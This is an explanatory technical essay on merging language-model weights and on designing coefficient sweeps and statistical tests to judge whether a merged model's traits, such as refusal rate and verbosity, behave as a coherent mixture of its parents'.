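# Testing whether a merged model behaves as a coherent mixture of its parent models

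## What is a merged model, and why might it behave like a mixture of its parents?

Model merging builds one neural network out of several by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns input into output, without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts a merged model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of its parents, with an ensemble, which runs several models and combines their predictions. Practitioners mostly merge models to pool skills, and they judge the result by test scores. But the arithmetic also combines whatever else training put into each model, such as its tone, its readiness to refuse a request or the values it expresses. The mechanics of merging give reasons both to expect and to doubt that these traits combine in proportion.

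### Base models, adapters and task vectors

A merge usually starts from a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning the same base model separately on two different datasets produces two networks of identical shape, which can serve as the parent models of a merge.

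Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the base model frozen and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 adapter trains a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, about 131,000 numbers in total, and adds their product to the frozen matrix. Anyone who merges two adapters should multiply out each product before averaging. Averaging the small matrices separately creates cross terms, in which part of one adapter multiplies part of the other, and these terms were in neither parent.

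A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and showed that adding or subtracting such a vector can add or remove a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until a classifier marked 57% of its outputs as toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little damage to its general ability to predict text. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the reduction came from the vector's direction and not just from changing the weights.

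### How the merging methods combine two parents

Write W for the base model's weights, a and b for the task vectors of parents A and B, and α for the merge coefficient. Linear merging computes

M(α) = (1 − α)·(W + a) + α·(W + b) = W + (1 − α)·a + α·b

The merged model is parent A at α = 0 and parent B at α = 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the plain average of the parents' weights. The right-hand form shows that merging keeps the base weights in full at every coefficient and scales down only the updates. Ilharco and colleagues used a variant called task arithmetic, W + λ·(a + b), and tuned the scaling factor λ on held-out data. This variant equals the plain average at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, both updates are added in full, and the merged weights no longer lie on the line between the parents.

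SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, treats each parent's weights as an arrow from the origin and follows an arc between the two arrowheads instead of a straight line. It first computes the angle Ω between the arrows and then replaces the linear coefficients with ratios of sines:

M(α) = (sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω)·(W + a) + (sin(αΩ) / sin Ω)·(W + b)

The arc keeps the merged arrow from becoming shorter than its parents, as the midpoint of a straight line would be. For close fine-tunes, a straight line hardly shortens the arrow anyway. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report by two independent developers on a tool for tracing models' ancestry, puts the cosine between fine-tunes of a shared base at 0.99 or more. The cosine is this high because both arrows consist almost entirely of the same W. At a cosine of 0.99, the angle is about 8 degrees, and SLERP with α = 0.5 gives each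 parent a coefficient of 0.5013 instead of 0.5. This difference shrinks with the square of the angle.

A published merge supports this. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted a linear model to sampled weights from a SLERP merge of two 7-billion-parameter models and compared the fitted coefficients with the recipe its maker had posted. The correlation across layers was 0.999 for the attention weights and 0.970 for the feed-forward weights. The maker had used a different coefficient in each layer, so a merge found online may have no single α. The near-equality holds only if SLERP operates on whole weights rather than on task vectors. Task vectors for different tasks are close to perpendicular, at least in the image models that Ilharco and colleagues examined, and SLERP gives two perpendicular vectors a coefficient of 0.71 each at the midpoint, rather than 0.5.

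TIES departs further from a straight line. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed it to stop task vectors from cancelling each other out, and it works in three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes (by default the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the surviving changes across parents and take the sign of the total.
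3. Merge: average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros, then multiply by a scaling factor and add the result to the base.

Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.6 in parent A and lowered it by 0.4 in parent B. Linear merging at α = 0.5 changes that weight by +0.1. TIES elects the positive sign and changes it by +0.6. With only two parents, TIES keeps just the larger change wherever their signs conflict. Where trimming leaves only one parent's change, TIES applies it in full, whereas linear merging would have halved it. Yadav and colleagues found that individual models performed about as well on their tasks with only the largest 20% of their changes. But they measured task accuracy, so their result doesn't show how much the other 80% affects a model's manner.

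DARE (drop and rescale) deletes a random fraction p of the entries in each task vector and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, so that every entry keeps its original value on average. It then combines the resulting vectors with a linear or TIES merge. Because the deletions are random, two DARE merges with identical settings but different seeds produce different models. Bin Adil and Aamir examined one merge that combined DARE and TIES over three parents with published merge weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Their linear fit estimated these weights as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but the random deletions left noise about as large as the task vectors themselves. Such a merge is close to linear in aggregate, but far from linear at the level of individual parameters.

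### Why the path between two fine-tunes stays usable

These formulas don't guarantee a working model. For example, a toy network with two weights, u and v, might output u·v times its input. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but their average, (0, 0), returns zero for every input. Large networks have vast numbers of such equivalent settings, because reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L of them for a simple network with L hidden layers of n units. Two networks that start from separate random weights will store corresponding features in different places, so averaging their weights blends unrelated features.

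A shared base removes most of this problem, since both parents inherit the same arrangement of units and fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. The resulting property has the name linear mode connectivity. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define it through the loss, the prediction error that training minimises. At each coefficient, in the notation used above, they compute

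barrier(α) = loss(M(α)) − ((1 − α)·loss(A) + α·loss(B))

Two models with similar losses are linearly mode connected if this quantity stays near zero all the way from α = 0 to α = 1. (Song and Zheng subtract the worse parent's loss instead, so barrier heights from different papers are not always comparable.)

Song and Zheng give an upper bound of (L/8)·‖a − b‖² on the barrier at the midpoint, where L here is a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves and ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the parents. Because the bound grows with the square of this distance, parents that have stayed close to their base merge much more safely. L is hard to estimate for a network with billions of weights, so the bound is more useful for explaining this tendency than for predicting how a particular merge will turn out.

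A low barrier is also limited evidence that a merged model behaves like a mixture of its parents, because it only shows that the models along the path still predict text competently. A blunt model and a flattering one can have equal losses, and so can all the models between them, whether the change from blunt to flattering is gradual or happens at a single point.

### What happens without a shared base

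In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) tested how much the common starting point matters. They started with DistilGPT-2, a small public language model with six layers, and trained a second model with the same architecture, GPT-C4, from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text. GPT-C4's weights were much farther from DistilGPT-2's than those of a fine-tuned copy of DistilGPT-2 were. They then merged the two pretrained models linearly at a range of coefficients and generated text from each merge.

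Every intermediate model wrote badly, and a grammar classifier gave high scores only to the models at the two ends of the path. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model (lower is better), rose over much of the path. At some points it fell below the parents' values, but the share of distinct word sequences also collapsed there. The text had become repetitive and therefore easy to predict, so perplexity alone would have made some of the broken models look better than their parents.

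That result came from one pair of small models in 2022, averaged without any attempt to match up their hidden units. Later work has undone part of the damage by aligning the models first. Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models separately, then looked for changes of internal coordinates that would align them without changing either model's behaviour. Plain averaging gave a loss barrier of 4.35. Reordering the units first reduced it to about 1.6, and also allowing rotations of the internal representations reduced it to 0.41.

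Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the approach to much larger models. Without alignment, the 2022 failure recurs at this scale. Two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, one pretrained on a text collection and the other on a deduplicated version of it, each have a perplexity of about 13 on Wikipedia text, but their plain average has a perplexity of 558. For a pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, perplexity rises from about 11 for the individual models to more than 30,000 midway between them. Alignment lowers the perplexity at the midpoint to 15.7 for Pythia and 51.8 for OLMo.

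Those post-repair figures probably overstate somewhat how well the merged models perform. Li and Shen fitted the alignment on the same kind of Wikipedia text they used to score it, and some merges near the ends of the path scored better than either parent, which suggests that they had adapted to that text. Other abilities recovered less. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an original 1-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 83.9% correctly, the plain average 35.5% and the aligned merge 64.4%. On the easy portion of the ARC school-science test, the corresponding scores were 56.7%, 29.1% and 37.2%.

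*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (August 2026) names two settings in which straight low-loss paths commonly appear between models: when the models share an early stretch of training, and when they have been aligned with each other. Only a shared base gives a usable path by plain arithmetic, and fitting an alignment by gradient descent is itself a kind of training.

### Why small updates should add up in proportion

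Connectivity gives a reason to expect a working model. The reason to expect proportional behaviour comes from calculus. Let f be any smooth measure of what a model does, for example the probability that it continues "The movie was" with a favourable word. For a small change d to the base weights,

f(W + d) = f(W) + g·d + ½·d·Hd + …

Here g is the gradient, which records how fast f changes as each weight changes, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the gradient itself changes. If fine-tuning moved the weights only slightly, the terms after g·d are negligible. Substituting the linear merge, d = (1 − α)·a + α·b, then gives

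f(M(α)) ≈ f(W) + (1 − α)·g·a + α·g·b ≈ (1 − α)·f(A) + α·f(B)

The merged model's score should lie on a straight line between its parents' scores. Rofin and colleagues used a version of this argument to explain why their fine-tuned models merged so smoothly, assuming that the weights stayed close to the base. Their training fitted this assumption well, since it ran for only 1,000 steps at a learning rate of just one millionth. Crisostomi (2026) reaches a compatible view in a doctoral thesis, *Model Merging*, by interpreting task vectors as approximate gradients under standard assumptions. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) extends the idea from outputs to internal features.

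The approximation fails first through the term with H. Keeping that term and working through the algebra gives the merged model's departure from the straight line:

f(M(α)) − ((1 − α)·f(A) + α·f(B)) ≈ −½·α(1 − α)·(b − a)·H(b − a)

The deviation is zero at both parents and, for given parents, largest at α = 0.5. Song and Zheng's bound is the same expression at the midpoint, with the loss as f and the worst possible curvature in place of H. The toy network from earlier shows how quickly the deviation grows as the updates get larger. Suppose the base is (1, 1) and the parents are (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2), each of which multiplies its input by 1.2. Their average, (1.1, 1.1), multiplies it by 1.21, which is only 0.01 off the line. If the updates are ten times larger, the parents are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and each multiplies its input by 3. Their average, (2, 2), multiplies it by 4, which neither parent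 does. The deviation has grown a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.

Curvature can also enter after a language model has used its weights to compute a raw score, or logit, for each possible token. The model converts these logits into probabilities with an S-shaped function. Suppose the logit gap between complying and refusing changes linearly from −4 in parent A to +4 in parent B. The probability of complying is then 2% for A and 98% for B. A quarter of the way from A to B, it is 12%, whereas a straight line between the parents' probabilities would give 26%. Generation adds to this, because one different token early in a reply changes the context for every token after it. Researchers who score whole replies as harmful or harmless are therefore measuring something much less smooth than the f in the expansion.

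The derivation also requires the merged update to be a weighted sum of a and b. TIES violates this at every weight where the signs of a and b conflict, so a TIES merge could deviate from the straight line even if the network were linear in its weights.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

A statistical mixture combines the parents' outputs by drawing each response from parent B with probability α and from parent A otherwise. Any score averaged over many responses then equals exactly (1 − α) times A's score plus α times B's, even if the parents are very different or have no common ancestry. A merged model averages the parents' weights instead, so this equality isn't guaranteed, and every claim about its outputs depends on the approximations above.

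Some ways of combining outputs don't produce a mixture. For example, some systems average logits, which amounts to multiplying probabilities together. Suppose one parent gives a word a probability of 90% and the other gives it 0.1%. Picking a parent at random produces the word 45% of the time. Averaging the logits, in a simple case with two possible words, produces it only about 9% of the time, because the second parent's very low probability pulls the result down sharply.

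Rofin and colleagues compared averaging weights with a logit-based method. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. They then shifted the base model's weights along the difference between the two fine-tuned models' weights, and separately shifted the base model's logits along the difference between their logits. For coefficients between 0 and 1, the two methods generated text with almost the same sentiment and perplexity. The expansion predicts this for small updates, and the result is good evidence for one trait in one lightly trained pair.

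People who merge models to combine their skills hope for something better than a mixture. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from eight image-classification tasks, and the resulting models kept on average 98.9% of the separate specialists' accuracy. In an equal output mixture of a traffic-sign specialist and a satellite-image specialist, by contrast, the wrong specialist would classify half of the traffic signs.

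## What would count as a coherent mixture?

Suppose parent A's replies run to about 50 words, parent B's run to about 250, and a merge of the two at α = 0.5 averages 150. Someone who calls this model a mixture of its parents could mean any of four things:

1. Betweenness: its average score lies between the parents' averages. Here, any average from 50 to 250 words qualifies.
2. Straight-line baseline: its average is (1 − α) times A's average plus α times B's, which comes to exactly 150 words.
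3. Output mixture: its responses have the same distribution as those of a system that picks a parent at random each time. Half its replies run to about 50 words and half to about 250.
4. Single disposition: it has one stable, intermediate way of responding, and reliably writes about 150 words.

A model that matches the output mixture also has its average on the straight line, and any point on that line lies between the parents. Neither inference works in reverse. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, merged fine-tuned versions of Laya, a small model that picks one option from a list and never writes text. A merge halfway between a general fine-tune and a specialist in sorting HR requests kept 83% of the specialist's gain. A merge halfway to a specialist in ignoring planted instructions kept only 33%. Both scores lie between the parents' scores, but the straight line predicts 50%. (Whether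 a score falls on the line also depends on the scale, as the earlier example of logits and probabilities showed.)

The first three claims can all be true of a model that has no single disposition. A model that matches the output mixture satisfies all three, but it never writes a 150-word reply. A model that always writes 120 words does have a single disposition, though it misses the straight line.

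### The output mixture as a comparison

For a prompt x and a response y, the output mixture is

P_mix(y | x) = (1 − α)·P_A(y | x) + α·P_B(y | x)

Building this baseline requires only both parents' replies to the same prompts, with no merging. The merged model then has to be compared with it prompt by prompt, because two systems can produce the same replies overall but give them to different prompts.

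Even an exact output mixture can fail betweenness when the score is for a whole conversation. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an output mixture on a commercial chat platform, where one of three chat models was picked at random to write each reply. Over 30 days, with at least 10,000 users in each group, people spent more time with the mixture than with any of its three components. Each model was replying to a history that the other models had partly written, so no component alone would have had the same conversation. A fair comparison should therefore score single replies, or pick a parent at the start of each conversation and keep it to the end.

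### Three models that refuse half the time

Take 100 prompts. Parent A always refuses 90 of them and always answers the other 10. Parent B always refuses 10 of A's 90 and answers everything else. That makes 10 prompts that both parents refuse, 80 that only A refuses and 10 that neither refuses. At α = 0.5, the straight-line baseline is a refusal rate of 50%, and three very different merged models could all hit it:

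| Merged model | The 10 prompts both parents refuse | The 80 prompts only A refuses | The 10 prompts neither refuses | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every prompt half the time | refuses half the time | refuses half the time | refuses half the time | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always refuses half the prompts | always refuses | always refuses 40, never the other 40 | never refuses | 0 | 0.25 |
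| Matches the output mixture | always refuses | refuses half the time | never refuses | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The last two columns split the total variance. If a refusal scores 1 and an answer scores 0, any model with a 50% refusal rate has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides a total of this kind into two parts, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had done before:

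total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the prompts' averages

Both works use the split to put error bars on test scores. For a merged model, it shows how much of the variation in behaviour is between replies to the same prompt and how much is between prompts. In the output mixture, each of the 80 contested prompts has a refusal rate of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the other 20 prompts have no variance, so the within-prompt part is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Those 20 prompts have refusal rates 0.5 away from the average, so the between-prompt part is 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05.

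The model that refuses every prompt half the time falls exactly on the straight line, but it differs from both parents on 20 prompts. Half the time, it answers the 10 requests that both parents always refuse, and it refuses the 10 that both always answer. For someone worried about safety, its answers to the requests that both parents refuse could matter more than its average refusal rate.

The split can be misleading when there are few replies per prompt. With five replies per prompt, a model that refuses every prompt half the time will by chance refuse some prompts four times and others once. This creates a variance of about 0.25 / 5 = 0.05 between prompts and leaves a naive within-prompt estimate of 0.20, which is the same as the true split for the output mixture. Multiplying the within-prompt estimate by n / (n − 1), where n is the number of replies per prompt, removes this bias.

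Sampling settings also affect how consistently a model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four ordinary chat models, 20 times each, and used another model to label each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5.1% at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token, to 23.6% at temperature 1. A merged model that refuses each prompt half the time at temperature 1 could therefore make the same choice on a given prompt nearly every time at temperature 0, even though its weights are unchanged.

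The instability in Larsen's data also clustered by subject. Of the copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while none of the self-harm requests were. None of these models was a merge of the kind discussed here, so variation among replies to the same prompt isn't by itself a sign of mixing. It is evidence of mixing when it exceeds the parents' own variation at the same temperature and appears on the prompts where the parents disagree.

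### Dominance, switching and novel behaviour

Dominance is one of several ways a merged model can fail to be a mixture. It means that the model scores much closer to one parent than its coefficient predicts. It can be measured with the effective coefficient, (M − A) / (B − A), where M is the merged model's score and A and B are the parents' scores. If the equal merge in the refusal example refused 85% of the prompts, its effective coefficient would be (0.85 − 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.90), or about 0.06, so it would score like a merge with about 6% of B in it. Researchers must judge how large a gap counts as dominance, and they should decide this before seeing the scores.

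Switching means that the merged model acts like A on some inputs and like B on the rest. Laya comes close to this when its parents differ only in their random seed. Two such fine-tunes disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions, and their weight average differed from each of them on 5.2%, which adds up to 10.4 percentage points. The average must differ from at least one parent wherever the parents disagree, which accounts for 9.5 of those points. The remaining 0.9 points come from decisions where the average matched neither parent, which make up only about 0.5% to 0.9% of the total.

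A merged model that matches at least one parent on every prompt may still have a single character, rather than two that it alternates between. Suppose 100 prompts are ordered from most to least harmful. Parent A refuses the first 90, parent B refuses the first 10 and the merged model refuses the first 50. The merged model always does what at least one parent does, and all its variance lies between prompts, as it would if the model switched between its parents. Yet it is natural to describe the model as having a single, moderately cautious disposition, with a threshold halfway between its parents' thresholds. A score that records only refusal or compliance can't distinguish this disposition from switching.

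Grouping prompts by topic helps distinguish a model with a halfway refusal threshold from one that switches between its parents' behavior by topic. If every topic contains the same range of harmfulness, the first model refuses about half the prompts in each topic, while the second refuses about 90% in some topics and 10% in others. This test only detects switching that follows the chosen grouping, so a model with similar refusal rates across topics might still switch based on something else, such as the prompt's language or length.

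Switching between inputs is also different from changing suddenly as the merging coefficient varies. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) merged two large DeepSeek models, one of which writes out its reasoning before answering. General ability changed gradually with the coefficient, but the visible reasoning appeared abruptly near equal weighting. Each merge could still have treated all its prompts alike. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) found that the main axis of variation in the internal representations of such merges had a correlation of 0.974 with the coefficient. That is evidence of gradual change from one merge to the next, but it doesn't rule out a single merge switching between prompts.

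Novel behaviour is anything that neither parent does. It can appear in an average, on particular prompts or in a combination of traits. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports that some merges of a direct-answering model and a reasoning model were more accurate than the reasoning parent and used fewer tokens. Whether a merged model appears novel can also depend on the measure. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025), merged models performed between their parents on tasks, but their internal representations could contain more linguistic information than those of either parent. Merging cannot add every ability, however. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes one that was strong after joint training but weak in both parents, and that no weighted average of the parents could achieve.

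### Looking at two traits at once

Averages for single traits lose information about which traits occur together. Suppose A gives terse refusals and B gives wordy, compliant answers. An equal merge that is terse half the time and refuses half the time could distribute its replies in at least two ways:

| Merged model | Terse refusal | Wordy compliance | Terse compliance | Wordy refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
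| Follows one whole parent at a time | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Blends the traits independently | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The first row covers both switching and the output mixture, since in both cases each reply is entirely like A's or entirely like B's. Terse compliance is the most informative pairing because neither parent produces it. The count should include only prompts on which the parents differ in both traits.

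Real parents are less absolute. If A is terse in 90% of its replies and refuses in 90%, B does each in 10%, and the traits are independent within each parent, an equal output mixture gives terse compliance in 9% of replies. Blending the two traits independently still gives 25%. In general, if the traits are independent within each parent, their covariance in an output mixture is

α(1 − α)·(T_A − T_B)·(R_A − R_B)

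where T is the rate of terse replies and R the rate of refusals. This equals 0.16 in the example and zero under independent blending. The covariance gives a researcher a number to predict in advance, instead of simply looking for a pairing that the parents rarely produce.

In this proposed test, formality or spelling would work better than length as the trait paired with refusal, because refusals tend to be short whatever the model's style. A model may also fail to combine two traits for reasons unrelated to merging. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a role-playing model that treated a neurotic, disagreeable accountant as contradictory, although such people exist. If a merged model never produces terse compliance, the researcher should prompt each parent for it explicitly. If the parents can't produce it either, its absence from the merge is weak evidence of switching.

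If the merged model shows a pairing of traits that neither parent has, it isn't always copying one whole parent. But it could still be switching between parents trait by trait. If it followed A's style on one set of prompts and B's refusals on another, overlapping set, it would produce all four pairings of style and refusal behavior. Evidence for a single disposition therefore also has to include intermediate results on graded measures, such as replies of middling length that give only part of the requested help.

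### The same behaviour everywhere, or the same rule?

So far, "stable" has had no exact meaning. The simplest definition, that a model behaves the same way in every context, is too strict because ordinary models fail it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as financial risk-taking and obedience. In some scenarios the model said what it would do itself, in others it gave advice, and in others it carried out a task. Within one of these settings, profiles from two halves of the scenarios had an average correlation of 0.933. Across settings, the same model's profiles had an average correlation of only 0.76, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97.

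Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda addressed it by describing personality as a set of "if … then …" patterns, and *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) applies this approach to language models. By this definition, behavior is coherent if it varies with context according to a stable rule. For example, a person who is anxious under stress and outgoing at parties is consistent if both patterns recur.

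Some evidence suggests that such rules are more repeatable than baseline rates. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) tested how readily model-driven agents gave to one another. Their baseline rate of giving rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model name stayed the same. Yet a report about the current partner reduced giving in every model snapshot tested. Some responses to conditions were less consistent, and a strong reaction to evidence given in percentages appeared in one snapshot but not in another.

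Averaging across contexts can also hide a rule completely. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) measured how often models abandon their own answer to agree with a user. Several models almost never did so when the test followed a personality questionnaire in the same session, but did so 75% to 100% of the time when the test was run in a separate session. The paper attributes the difference to the questionnaire, in which the models had just described themselves as independent. An average over both conditions would suggest that the models are moderately agreeable, which does not match their behavior in either one.

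A stable rule is the better definition of coherence, but it is a permissive one. "Act like A on legal questions and like B on medical ones" is a stable rule as well, so a model can be coherent without being a blend. A claim of a single intermediate disposition therefore needs evidence of two kinds. The merged model should be as predictable on new prompts as its parents are, and in each kind of context it should fall between what the parents do in that same context. Reproducible averages aren't enough for predictability, because an output mixture has perfectly reproducible averages while its individual replies jump between parents. (Whether the model's preferences also form a consistent ranking, rather than running in a circle, is a further matter.)

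### A language model as a distribution over personas

One influential account of language models questions whether the parents themselves have a single disposition. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player of 20 questions who never settles on an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. Every reply narrows the set of characters that the model could still be playing. For base models, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as a formula:

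p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z)·p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context and z is the state of an imagined speaker, including their beliefs, goals and emotions. The model behaves as though it first picks a speaker who fits the context and then writes what that speaker would say. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this idea to assistants. In this account, later training is evidence about what the Assistant character is like, which makes some versions of it more probable and others less, but still leaves a distribution over characters rather than a single one.

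If this is right, a merged model could acquire an intermediate disposition that was already present in both parents. Suppose A's distribution is 79% strict, 20% moderate and 1% lax, and B's is the reverse. An output mixture leaves the moderate character at 20%. If merging instead took the normalized geometric mean of the two distributions, as averaging logits does with word probabilities, the moderate character would rise to 53%, because it is the only one with a substantial probability in both parents. The arithmetic of merging doesn't determine which of these happens, so this is a possibility to test, not a prediction.

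The account also suggests a test with conversations. Suppose A refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time, B refuses it 10% of the time, and a conversation contains two such requests. A system that picks a parent at random for each reply refuses the second request 50% of the time, whatever it did with the first. If the system instead keeps one parent for the whole conversation, it refuses the second request 82% of the time after refusing the first. A merged model that treats its own earlier replies as evidence about its character should behave more like the system that keeps one parent. The parents need the same test, since any model may repeat a refusal that is already in its context.

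An appendix to *The Persona Selection Model* shows how hard switching can be to recognise. In its example, a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and the denials would read the same. A follow-up question about an event in 2023 could distinguish the two, because only Alice would know the answer. This works like the trait-pairing test, since Bob can't both know about 2023 and deny knowing about the Olympics.

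The persona account faces serious objections. Kang and colleagues restrict their formula to base models. They argue that instruction-tuned models can no longer be described simply as mixtures of this kind, because their training pushes them towards one consistent voice. In their tests, base models predicted human dialogue about as well as their own output, whereas instruction-tuned models predicted their own output much better. This objection applies to most merges that people chat with, because their parents are instruction-tuned. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights existing characters. They also report an unmerged assistant that called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct in a single reply, so a contradiction in a merged model need not come from the merge.

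A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the account could have explained opposite results equally well for most of its evidence, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. An author replied that some of the opposite results would have been very hard to present as support. For example, training a model on outdated bird names made it answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and the account could hardly have predicted a more modern character instead.

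The commenter's worry still applies to the broad claim that a model is a mixture of personas. If anything can count as a persona, any pattern of responses fits the claim, because one can posit a separate character for each response. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* doesn't claim that the characters exist as explicit parts inside the model. Merging allows a narrower claim that could be shown false, because the researcher can question both parent models and has set the proportion between them.

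## How is a sweep over merge coefficients designed and read?

In a sweep, researchers merge the same parents at different coefficients and give every merge the same tests. A single merge at α = 0.5 that scores halfway between its parents is consistent with a straight line, a steep S-curve or a sudden step, and a sweep can tell these apart. Researchers often test only one coefficient, though. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), for example, merged a refusal model with a harm classifier only at 0.5 and left a sweep to future work.

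### Checking the parents

Some problems that look like effects of merging come from the parents. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, audited public LoRA adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They found some adapters that didn't match the stated version of the base model and others whose updates were close to zero. Including such adapters inflated the measured interference between merged adapters by about 10 percentage points. When they repeated the audit for a Mistral model, two of four candidate adapters failed. Adapters with near-zero updates are especially misleading in a sweep because they are almost identical to the base model, so the sweep only reduces the other parent's contribution.

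The merging software can also distort the coefficient. Averaging the adapters' small matrices separately creates the cross terms described earlier. It also multiplies each parent's own update by the square of its coefficient, as the algebra in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows. At α = 0.5, each parent then contributes a quarter of its update instead of half, and at α = 0.1, parent B contributes 1% instead of 10%.

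Adding even a single adapter to the base weights can change the fine-tuned model's answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared fine-tuned models before and after this step, with the weights stored in a 16-bit number format. Only 3 of 51 models passed the test, which required the two versions to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and their headline rates to differ by no more than 2 percentage points. One training method had a weaker effect after the step, possibly because rounding erased its many small weight changes. The parents in a sweep should therefore be the merging script's output at α = 0 and α = 1, so they go through the same rounding as the merges.

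Scoring can fail at the endpoints too. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) tested eight fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The base model scored 66.2%, but one maths specialist scored only 5.8% because it wrote its answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. A merge that returned to the usual format would appear to beat the straight-line baseline by a wide margin without being any better at maths.

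### Running the sweep

Five evenly spaced coefficients (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) are a sensible minimum for a sweep. Simple curvature deviates most from a straight line at the midpoint, and the quarter points can reveal an S-curve that crosses the line there. Coefficients outside this range can help build a better model. Aharon and colleagues' search, for instance, gave a maths adapter a coefficient of −0.5. But subtracting a parent is extrapolation, so the result isn't evidence about mixtures.

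Next, both parents, the base model and every merge answer the same prompts under the same settings. The base model matters because merging can weaken both parents' updates at once. If the two task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the combined update at α = 0.5 is 71% as long as either. Suppose both parents refuse 80% of a set of requests, the base model refuses 20% and the equal merge refuses 50%. The merge may have moved back towards the base model, but without the base model's result, its lower refusal rate would look like novel behaviour.

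Retention also depends on the base score. It is calculated as (M − base) / (A − base), where M is the merge's score and A is the parent's. If the base scores 50% on a two-way classification test, the same as guessing, then a merge that scores 70% when its parent scores 90% has kept half of the parent's improvement over the base. Dividing 70 by 90 would overstate retention as 78%.

The researcher then samples several replies to each prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this to reduce noise, but advises against changing the temperature for that purpose.

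The usual formula for confidence intervals makes them too narrow if it treats related answers as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this by resampling whole questions. Two of its question sets each contain 30 questions with six paraphrases of each, and answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. Kaplan also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

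Kaplan's method includes a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. In a sweep, the researcher can run this test on each parent before looking at the merges. Most of the noise in Kaplan's experiments came from the models' own variability, not from the AI judge that scored their answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

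The last step is to subtract the straight-line baseline from each merge's score:

D(α) = M(α) − ((1 − α)·A + α·B)

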